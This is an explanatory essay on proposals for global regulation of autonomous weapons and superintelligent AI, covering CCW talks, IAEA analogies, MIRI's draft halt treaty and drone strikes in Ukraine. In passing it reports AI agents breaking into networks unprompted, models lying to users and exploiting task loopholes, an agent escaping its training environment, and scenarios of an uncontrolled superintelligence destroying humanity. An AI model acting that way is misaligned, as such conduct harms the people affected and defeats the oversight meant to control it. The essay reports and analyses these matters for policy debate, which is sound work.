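# Would global regulators for autonomous weapons and superintelligent AI work?

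## What a global regulatory authority would be and what it would regulate

A global regulatory authority for artificial intelligence would be an international body that can set binding rules for the technology and check or enforce compliance. No such body exists. Its advocates hold that only a worldwide body can manage machines whose dangers would cross borders. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), three founders of the AI company OpenAI (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in spring 2023, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea. The IAEA is the agency that inspects civilian nuclear plants. Opponents think a global AI regulator would do harm and would probably fail. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around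 AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market R Street Institute in Washington, Thierer (2023) called control by a global regulatory authority "both unwise and unlikely to work".

Thierer, like many others in the public debate, judges autonomous weapons and superintelligent AI together, but they have little in common as things to regulate.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Official texts use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), while campaigners call them killer robots. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants new rules for these weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how they work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure properties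 such as heat, light, movement, shape or speed. The system compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of one type of military vehicle, and attacks if they match. The person who activated the weapon therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't require AI. A landmine qualifies. At least in some modes, the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against incoming missiles also qualify, as do certain "loitering" munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. The ICRC leaves out drones that merely navigate by themselves, missiles that lock on to a target a person has already chosen, and software that helps a commander decide. The last exclusion is large, because an army could have AI draw up its target lists and still own no autonomous weapon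 in this sense.

The US Defense Department applies much the same test. Its directive defines these weapons mainly by the role of the human operator, not by the sophistication of the technology (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In March 2026, the research service wrote that international forums had no agreed definition. On 4 September, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states negotiate about these weapons, agreed on the basic elements of one, according to Italy's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The June draft, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), described weapons combined with components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator.

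The scope of the agreed wording depends partly on understandings that the chair of the expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record before the adoption. In an automatic transcript from the United Nations, which is not an official record, he calls the text a "working characterization" that depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A gun that normally waits for an operator's command but can fire by itself would presumably count. The text seems to exclude a weapon that its users send against one particular formation they have identified, but it covers a weapon that is given only a class of objects and picks its own targets from that class. The parties share this wording but disagree about its purpose. At the same meeting, Türkiye offered to join the consensus on the understanding that the characterization is merely descriptive, and added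 that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present; many of the weapons stay fixed in one place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are a long-standing exception. But the ICRC also sees these practices loosening, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) cites growing reports of autonomous weapons already on the battlefield. The general laws of war apply to all autonomous weapons, but according to a March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint, binding standards written specifically for them remain "virtually non-existent".

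A regulator of autonomous weapons would face a large and varied set of devices, some of them crude and cheap. Armed forces already hold them and have strong reasons to keep the details secret. The ICRC also worries that armed groups could acquire or modify them.

### Superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. People sometimes use the term loosely to include artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that roughly matches humans across most such tasks. Thierer treats the two as the same. No company has shown that it has a superintelligent system, and researchers disagree about whether and when anyone will build one.

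A regulator would therefore have no superintelligent system to examine and would have to regulate the development that could lead to one. In one respect this is easier than regulating weapons, because the developers nearest to the frontier are a handful of companies that train their models on very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide. Many proposals therefore regulate compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system. They often set a training threshold, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model above which rules apply. Thierer noted in 2023 that some people already wanted developers to seek a regulator's approval before building models beyond a certain size.

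A threshold based on computing power is a weak guide to what a model can do, because a better training method can produce a more capable model from the same computing power. Chips and models are also dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses, or both harmless and dangerous ones. A rule about large training runs therefore directly affects companies that sell office software and medical research tools, while a rule about ship-defence guns doesn't affect the civilian economy.

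The two technologies also differ in what a rule would forbid. Weapons law can do a good deal by restricting use, including where a system may operate, for how long and against what targets. The ICRC also wants to ban the development of some types, but states have been moving the other way. Human Rights Watch reports that the September 2026 text lost its references to design and development after objections from Russia, the United States and others. People who fear superintelligence usually fear that its makers would be unable to control it once it existed. On that view, a rule that applied only to use would come too late, so the rule would have to restrict development.

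### What powers such a body could hold

"Global regulator" can mean a body as weak as a conference secretariat or as strong as a police force, so it helps to rank the possible powers from weakest to strongest.

1. Convening: the body brings states together to talk, and they decide for themselves.
2. Scientific assessment: it tells governments what researchers know about a danger, without telling them what to do.
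3. Standards: it writes technical or safety rules, which states may then put into their own law.
4. Licensing: nobody may build or run a certain kind of system without a permit, which the body itself grants or whose conditions it sets.
5. Inspection: it sends people or instruments to find out whether states are keeping the rules.
6. Sanction: it can punish a state that breaks them.

Four existing institutions come up constantly in the debate, and their powers differ widely. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, is among the weakest. Its parties negotiate limits on particular weapons and decide by consensus, so one objecting state can block a new measure, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. Its expert group on autonomous weapons had just ten days of meetings in 2026, according to UNODA (the UN's disarmament office).

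The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) only has the power to assess. Since 1988 it has summarised climate research for governments, which remain free to ignore it. *Proposal for an International Panel* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a counterpart for AI. Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, were among those who co-wrote it.

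Two existing arms-control agencies carry out inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and linked to the UN, sends inspectors to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which began work in 1997, watched states destroy their declared chemical weapons, and they visit industrial plants that could make more. Members of both agencies have cheated, and the agencies can't do much to punish them beyond restricting their membership privileges. The UN Security Council can impose economic sanctions that apply worldwide, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

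International bodies do the least in the middle of the scale. In civil aviation, for instance, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards, but national authorities license the pilots and aircraft. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, names ICAO among the precedents that scholars of AI institutions draw on. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) address this middle region by proposing to extend a regime of standards, licensing and liability to the global level. Their plan covers only civilian AI, so it would not change how autonomous weapons are regulated.

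Some proposed institutions would have no power over anyone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sets out four models. A Commission on Frontier AI would do for AI roughly what the IPCC does for climate change. An Advanced AI Governance Agency would make and enforce rules, but the paper lists difficulties in getting states to participate, keeping up with risks that change quickly, and staying within a sensible remit. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread the technology, and an AI Safety Project would do safety research. Somebody who supports "an international institution for AI" may have any of these in mind.

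None of the four existing institutions is a global regulatory authority in the full sense. The IAEA is popularly seen as the closest, but its inspectors mostly check commitments that states have already made to one another. The agency cannot impose new obligations on a state that refuses them. A literal "IAEA for AI" would have no commitments to check until states agreed to a treaty.

### Treaty, forum and authority

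A treaty binds the states that join it, a forum is a place for talks, and an authority is a body with its own powers. Each can exist without the others. Diplomats often call a treaty a "legally binding instrument", a term that covers both free-standing treaties and protocols added to existing ones, but not declarations or codes of conduct. Nuclear arms control has all three. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 contains the promise not to spread nuclear weapons, its parties meet every few years to debate it, and the IAEA checks compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore counts an IAEA for AI and an NPT for AI as two institutions. The CCW is a treaty and a forum but has no inspectorate. No agency checks the arsenals of the states that accepted its protocol against blinding lasers, although the protocol binds them.

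Most proposals on autonomous weapons follow the blinding-laser pattern. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a legally binding instrument, but no regulator. The instrument would ban weapons triggered by the presence of people and restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) is also pressing states to start negotiating an instrument. States have not yet agreed to even this much. In November 2026 the CCW's parties gave themselves two years to work out an instrument but left open whether it will be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

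Several proposals on superintelligence call for an inspectorate, including the one from OpenAI's founders, which takes the IAEA as its model. These advocates believe that one hidden project could endanger everybody, so a promise that nobody checks would be worth very little, whereas a weapons treaty may do some good even when a few states cheat.

An objection to one kind of proposal may not apply to the other. Even if a world inspectorate would become tyrannical, or no great power would let foreign officials into its data centres, that wouldn't count against a ban on weapons that hunt people, which involves no inspectorate and no data centres. Thierer opposes control by a central authority and bans on development, but he allows that "global agreements and accords" can help against some malicious uses of AI and robotics. His slogan is therefore not a case against every weapons treaty, though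 he has separate doubts about treaties, mostly to do with compliance. Similarly, the success of an old weapons ban is weak evidence that an AI inspectorate could work.

### Unwise and unworkable

Whether global control is "unwise" is a separate question from whether it is "unlikely to work." Thierer asks how practical such control would be, and then whether trying to reduce one danger could create different and even bigger ones. The second concern is generally called risk substitution.

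A global authority could work and still be unwise. States might join and obey it, then find that they have built something oppressive or lost medicines and growth that freer research would have brought. It could just as easily be a good idea that no government will sign up to. These two objections, that an authority would do harm and that it would not work, conflict to some extent. An authority that states ignore is poorly placed to oppress anyone, and the powers that would make it effective, above all inspection and sanction, are also the ones people fear. A critic can still raise both objections, for example by arguing that careful states would obey and fall behind while reckless ones cheated. But that argument assumes a regime that only partly works, and it has to be made for a particular design.

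Whether a global regulator would work depends on agreement, verification and enforcement. Agreement means that the states that matter would join, which for superintelligence are above all the United States and China, and for weapons are a much longer list. Verification means that others could tell whether a state was keeping the agreement. Enforcement means that they could do something about it if a state broke the rules. The objection that a regulator would be unwise has to be judged separately, by the dangers of the authority itself, and it applies most to the strongest proposals for superintelligence. A weapons treaty with no central body poses little of this danger, but it also leaves nobody to check compliance.

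## The case for an international authority over superintelligent AI

Advocates of an international authority start from a claim about who would be in danger. When a chemical plant leaks, the people nearby suffer and people on another continent don't. An uncontrolled superintelligence, on this view, would leave nobody at a safe distance. The argument has four steps:

1. A superintelligence that escaped human control would endanger everyone, wherever its makers had built it.
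2. A state therefore cannot protect itself just by stopping its own companies from building one.
3. Rival companies and rival states won't stop on their own, because each expects the others to carry on.
4. So all of them have to hold back together, and each has to be able to check on the others.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this argument in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and attach a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence.

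### Which steps people dispute

Few people would deny that a superintelligence nobody could control would be a problem for every country. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) reports that even the much weaker autonomous AI agents of 2026 broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Australian government networks and the code repository RubyGems, though nobody had explicitly told them to. The serious dispute is about how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence.

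Scher and colleagues think it is likely because of how companies make these systems. An AI model's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, which are set by an automated training process rather than by engineers. Nobody can tell from the weights why the model made a choice or what it would do in a new situation, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, even though their developers try to prevent it. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might wipe out humans deliberately, to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

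Scher and colleagues rely on expert opinion for the odds of catastrophe. In a 2023 survey, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if someone develops AI that outperforms humans at every task. So most respondents apparently put the chance below 10 percent, and all were guessing about a system no one has seen. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already impose strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry.

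Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, but he disagrees with MIRI about whether careful work can lower it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks the risk depends on how developers train, examine and safeguard their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

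If loss of control is a real possibility, a country gains little by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These rough estimates from 2025 are for reaching that year's frontier, and nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is.

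Some people think a state can also protect itself by staying ahead in AI. Anthropic argues in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI from others. Scher and colleagues doubt that the defences would arrive in time. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have powerful AI before anyone has secured the computers that run essential services. A lead also does not protect a country if its own system escapes control.

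The claim that competitors won't stop alone describes a collective action problem. Even if every developer would rather see everyone stop than see everyone race, a developer that stops while the others race loses its market and barely reduces the danger, so each keeps going. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would happen without him, according to Scher and colleagues.

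How hard it would be to end such a race depends on what the developers believe. A developer who is convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone has no reason to build it once the others have stopped, and only needs to be sure that they have. But one who thinks that careful people can build it safely would still be tempted to go ahead, and would have no competitors. Inspections might therefore be enough if everyone shared MIRI's fears, but an agreement that includes more optimistic developers also needs penalties.

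Companies sometimes hold back without waiting for their rivals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from its training environment. The company says it did so "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic then postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But these pauses last weeks, and MIRI thinks the world may need a pause lasting decades.

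Even if all of this is right, it shows only that rivals need shared limits they can verify, not that they need a world agency. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles under bilateral treaties. An agency becomes more useful as more countries take part, since dozens of governments can't all inspect one another and most lack an intelligence service that could monitor the others.

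### Proposals from 2021 to 2026

Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, imagined an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), two years before OpenAI's founders made their suggestion. He wanted industry to keep writing most technical standards, because standards can change faster than laws. He reserved the agency for "red lines", meaning activities that states should prohibit outright. His most obvious candidates were weaponised AI and AI that nobody could contain, so one agency would have covered both autonomous weapons and superintelligence.

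Chesterman did not expect scientists to maintain such limits by themselves. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to put off the riskiest gene-splicing experiments, and many countries soon turned their guidelines into law or funding conditions. But nearly all the biologists worked at public institutions, and most of the leading ones could meet in one place. AI researchers are scattered among competing companies, so he thought any rule they set for themselves would be hard to monitor and even harder to enforce.

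The IAEA appealed to him because of the bargain behind it. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that an international organisation should control everything to do with atomic power, from raw materials to power stations. The Soviet Union distrusted their motives and refused. In 1953 President Eisenhower instead proposed to the United Nations that nuclear technology be spread widely and that states be asked to renounce the bomb in exchange. The IAEA was set up four years later to check that they kept their side of the bargain.

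Such a bargain would be harder to strike over superintelligence. A country can have nuclear power and medical isotopes without a bomb, but people who want superintelligence expect the greatest benefits from the systems that a red line would forbid. An agency would have to offer something less valuable in return, such as access to weaker AI.

OpenAI's founders suggested more specific powers in May 2023. According to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI*, the authority they proposed would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies would first draw up a list of requirements that countries could adopt. Models below a "significant capability threshold" would need no licence or audit, and national governments would still decide matters such as what a chatbot may say. Quartz was sceptical of the model,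 citing North Korea, which joined the IAEA in 1974, expelled its inspectors and left in 1994. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea soon afterwards, which gave it some diplomatic standing, though he can't create an agency unless member states want one.

None of these people proposed to stop the research, but Scher and colleagues recount that in late 2025 tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and ordinary citizens signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public firmly backed building it. The signatories did not say who would judge whether these conditions had been met. MIRI's draft treaty is an attempt to work out what such a ban would involve.

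Altman privately returned to the idea of an agency in October 2026. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that he had told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) dates that report to 19 October and attributes it to two people with knowledge of the meeting, so the proposals are not published OpenAI policy. One proposal was an international agency like the IAEA. It would audit the most powerful systems before release and control how much computing power the world uses, according to Infobae. Inc. Russia adds that the agency would need the cooperation of the countries that build frontier models, including China.

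Altman called the next option the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The main laboratories would merge, or work under one organisation like CERN, the European centre for particle physics, and supply models to member countries. The last was the "Eliezer plan", in which a single developer builds AI that improves itself and becomes rich enough to cut its rivals off from chips. It is named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, although MIRI's treaty would stop any developer from getting that far. Altman said of this plan, "Obviously I think that one's terrible," as quoted in The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. He reportedly favoured the agency.

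He also reportedly told the staff that OpenAI could not let itself lose ground to its competitors, and that it would choose among the options within a year. He would apparently like somebody to restrain the whole industry, but will keep racing until somebody does. The collective-action argument predicts this behaviour, but one would also expect it from a company that supports regulation in principle and is in no hurry to be regulated.

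### MIRI's draft agreement

The United States and China would run the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, as the first members of an Executive Council that could later admit other states with great power or special influence over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. The founders would keep the council small so that it could change the rules quickly, although the coalition would try to recruit every country. Unlike in the UN General Assembly, where states are equal, countries that joined later would have little say over the limits they accepted on their own research.

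Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to join once the United States and China have agreed. Members would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and reluctant states might face economic sanctions.

The central rule would limit the computation used in new training runs. The coalition would ban runs above 10^24 operations. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and coalition authorities would monitor them. Runs below 10^22 would not be restricted by size. People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10^24 operations.

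The ban would immediately prohibit training runs of a size that companies have already completed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both are free for anyone to download, and neither was the strongest model of 2025, yet repeating either run would take four or five times the permitted amount of training. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. They chose a low limit because they think one set too high could be fatal, whereas one set too low would deprive the world of some useful AI. The parties could change the limit during the negotiations or afterwards.

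To enforce a limit on operations, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. It would therefore find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

As a rough estimate, suppose an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second during training, around half its peak at low precision. Sixteen of them, the most allowed in an unmonitored cluster, would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so such a cluster could hardly break the ban. But it could reach 10^22 in about a week, so the chip rule by itself would not stop a developer from doing small runs without the legally required approval.

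The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms could undermine the training limits. The coalition would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Members would draw on their experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal. Scher and colleagues think the checks are manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also make sure that medium-sized training runs used approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research.

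States that did not join would be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a country or group tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project.

The halt has no fixed end. Scher and colleagues suggest it might end when researchers have a years-long record of solving problems of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. There should also be a consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments might want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power as well. These conditions leave a lot to judgement, and under the draft the Executive Council would presumably decide whether they had been met. Its first two members might disagree, and each would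 worry that the other was preparing to start first.

### Licences and tests instead of a halt

Company leaders mostly want to keep building while others check their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". According to UA.News, his sequel proposes legislation under which government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and a regulator could forbid the release of one that proved too dangerous. These would be powers under American law, so they would not bind a Chinese laboratory.

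OpenAI's public proposals are more international but vaguer about what powers an authority would have. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and incident-reporting procedures. Altman made the same call for shared standards at the UN Security Council that month. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, goes further and accepts limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

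OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards a threshold by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This improves on counting operations in one respect, because it measures the model itself and not what went into it, but it is still an indirect measure of danger. Constantin also notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. MIRI's draft specifies all three.

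In a July 2026 letter described by IFP, a think tank in Washington, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They wanted the government to have the option ready. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

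MIRI objects to licensing because a licensing body needs to know what a safe system looks like. Scher and colleagues say nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, an agency could run every test it had and still approve a system that later escaped control. Amodei believes developers can learn what they need from the models they are building now. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about how a dangerous one might behave. He describes the current ones as an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks an extra year or two of studying them before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

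The choice between a halt and a licence depends on whether lessons from today's models will still hold for much stronger ones, which nobody can test in advance. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that good engineering solves most of the safety problems of current systems, but considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. He thinks the company encourages others to race to superintelligence while also encouraging them to be careful.

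### Why MIRI rejects cheaper plans

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors, and hurting industry and financial markets. They also concede that a government could abuse some of the powers the plan grants, though they think the current race carries a greater risk of tyranny. They defend accepting these drawbacks by going through the parts of the plan that a reader might want to drop.

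Scher and colleagues argue against delaying a halt until the danger is clearer, because developers cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Once a dangerous model exists, controlling training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to control who runs the model and for what purpose, which would take much more intrusive monitoring. During the delay, chips would spread, and states might build secret data centres.

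Others would drop the research ban and keep only the limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 operations would achieve in a little over four years what takes 10^24 today. A developer could then, without permission, match the strongest system that the treaty allows at the start even with approval. Eventually consumer computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by itself brought roughly two years' worth of improvement. The case for restricting research is therefore strong if one accepts the rest of the plan, but the restriction also makes the plan much harder to accept, since governments would be policing what scientists may study.

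Scher and colleagues say a shorter halt, of perhaps five years, might reduce the risk substantially. They still want the treaty to allow for a long one, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be and governments could end the halt early. AI companies hope to shorten the work by having AI do the alignment research. MIRI doubts this will work, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and systems strong enough to solve it may already be too dangerous to trust.

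Registration should be mandatory for old chips as well as new ones. It would be cheaper to track only new chips, or to let owners register old ones voluntarily, but the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a shrinking share of the total. And if registration were voluntary, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

Scher and colleagues would let the existing chips survive, a large concession to cost. This shortens the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to build what the agreement forbids after abandoning it. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that supply them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others time to intervene. With the data centres intact, it might move quickly. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce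 the rules would make up for this, but they don't claim to have found the best balance.

They write that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, but this is a guess about how politicians respond to a risk that experts dispute. For now, they suggest that countries adopt the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the more burdensome restrictions as support grows. Arms control has often developed this way.

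But gradual adoption fits badly with the rest of their argument. They say the plan would probably work if governments adopted it soon, and that delay could ruin it. They wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research, because after that progress might accelerate beyond anyone's control. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI's growing ability to build its successors was already making progress much faster, and that this was starting to happen across the industry. If he is right, a treaty that began with confidence-building might impose its limits on training too late for them to be enough.

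## The case for binding international rules on autonomous weapons

The case for regulating autonomous weapons, unlike the case for regulating superintelligence, can use evidence from war. Most of the recent evidence comes from Ukraine, but it needs sorting because journalists call many kinds of drones "autonomous" without saying whether a person approved the target.

### What armies have used

Most "AI drones" in Ukraine attack targets that a person has picked. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link shortly before impact, so software takes over the steering. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack by a Bumblebee, a small Ukrainian quadcopter. A soldier compared the drone's camera image with a digital map and confirmed the target, a warehouse near the village of Borysivka. The pilot then flipped a switch to hand control to the software. The drone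 lost contact with both men on the way down but still hit the warehouse wall.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that this kind of guidance raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. But the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon does not cover such guidance, or navigation that compares camera images with stored satellite maps.

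Some attacks are harder to classify. In June 2025 Ukraine used lorries to smuggle drones close to Russian air bases, and reported hitting 41 aircraft. Some drones lost their signal. Ukraine said these continued along a planned route and their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. Planners had chosen the bases, but apparently nobody approved those particular strikes.

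The best-documented case of a drone selecting its own target is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that operators programmed the drone to fly to the station and its software then picked the final target, probably propane tanks. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna through which an operator could have steered it, and none of the roughly six drones in its group transmitted radio signals. The investigators also found small Nvidia computers on board the drones. The one in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code for the kinds of target it was trained to attack.

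This is good evidence that nobody was flying the drone, although it comes from one side in the war, and the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. So the victims died because the drone crashed, not because its software misidentified them. Interia's *Pierwszy taki atak w Ukrainie?* reports that Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it a pre-programmed tool trained to track specific objects. The ICRC's definition still seems to cover the drone, because its software was looking for anything that matched a general description of a propane tank.

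Ukraine has also tested a fully autonomous system, against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Tom's Hardware reported that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. These accounts seem to conflict with the CSIS report, which found no full autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield, though the report's dated examples are from 2024 and it may have missed small trials. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian drone analyst, also says that humans largely remain in control of the systems now in the field, according to UNIAN. Both armies are probably testing autonomous attack on a small scale, while people still choose the great majority of targets.

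There is much less evidence from elsewhere. Activists say drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but that no army has deployed them widely, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

### Legal judgements that depend on the moment

The main legal argument for new rules concerns two principles of humanitarian law, also called the laws of war. Distinction means that soldiers may attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits attacks even on these targets if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

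Proponents say that a person must make both judgements about the actual attack. The user of an autonomous weapon can't do so because they don't know in advance what it will strike. The ICRC concludes that the user must instead make sure in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. This may be feasible for an hour over an empty stretch of sea, but hardly in a city.

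Distinguishing lawful targets from unlawful ones is hardest when the targets are people. A civilian who steals guns from a base to sell them keeps legal protection from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for the duration of the theft, yet a camera would record the same thing in both cases. A soldier laying down a weapon to surrender may look to a sensor like one about to shoulder it. The United States treats a white flag as a request to negotiate, while France treats it as a surrender. Vehicles can be difficult too, since a requisitioned civilian lorry is a lawful target only while it is carrying troops.

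Proportionality also depends on things the weapon's sensors cannot measure. The value of destroying a radar depends on what the rest of the army is doing that day, and the harm depends on who is nearby.

Part of this argument depends on what machines can't yet do, and that part may weaken as they improve. Castel and Castel, in *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*, a Canadian law article from around 2016, thought that programmers would probably one day give robots values based on humanitarian law, and some opponents of a ban expect machines to spare more civilians than soldiers do. But the ICRC also holds that humanitarian law places its duties on human commanders, who cannot delegate them to a machine. If that is right, better software does not remove those duties, although it would help a commander predict what the weapon will do.

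The Zaporizhzhia strike gives the legal argument only limited support. Software that recognises propane tanks can't determine whether they supply an army, which could make them a lawful target. But the Russian operators had already chosen the petrol station. If the station was a civilian object, a pilot who attacked the same tanks by remote control would have broken the law just as clearly.

### Responsibility and dignity

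Convicting someone of an unlawful killing in war generally requires proof of what that person intended or knew. After an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, the commander can say that nobody aimed it at them, the programmer that the commander used it in the wrong place, and the manufacturer that it met its specification. All three may be telling the truth. Proponents therefore want rules that keep a person in control of each attack, so that someone can be held responsible for it.

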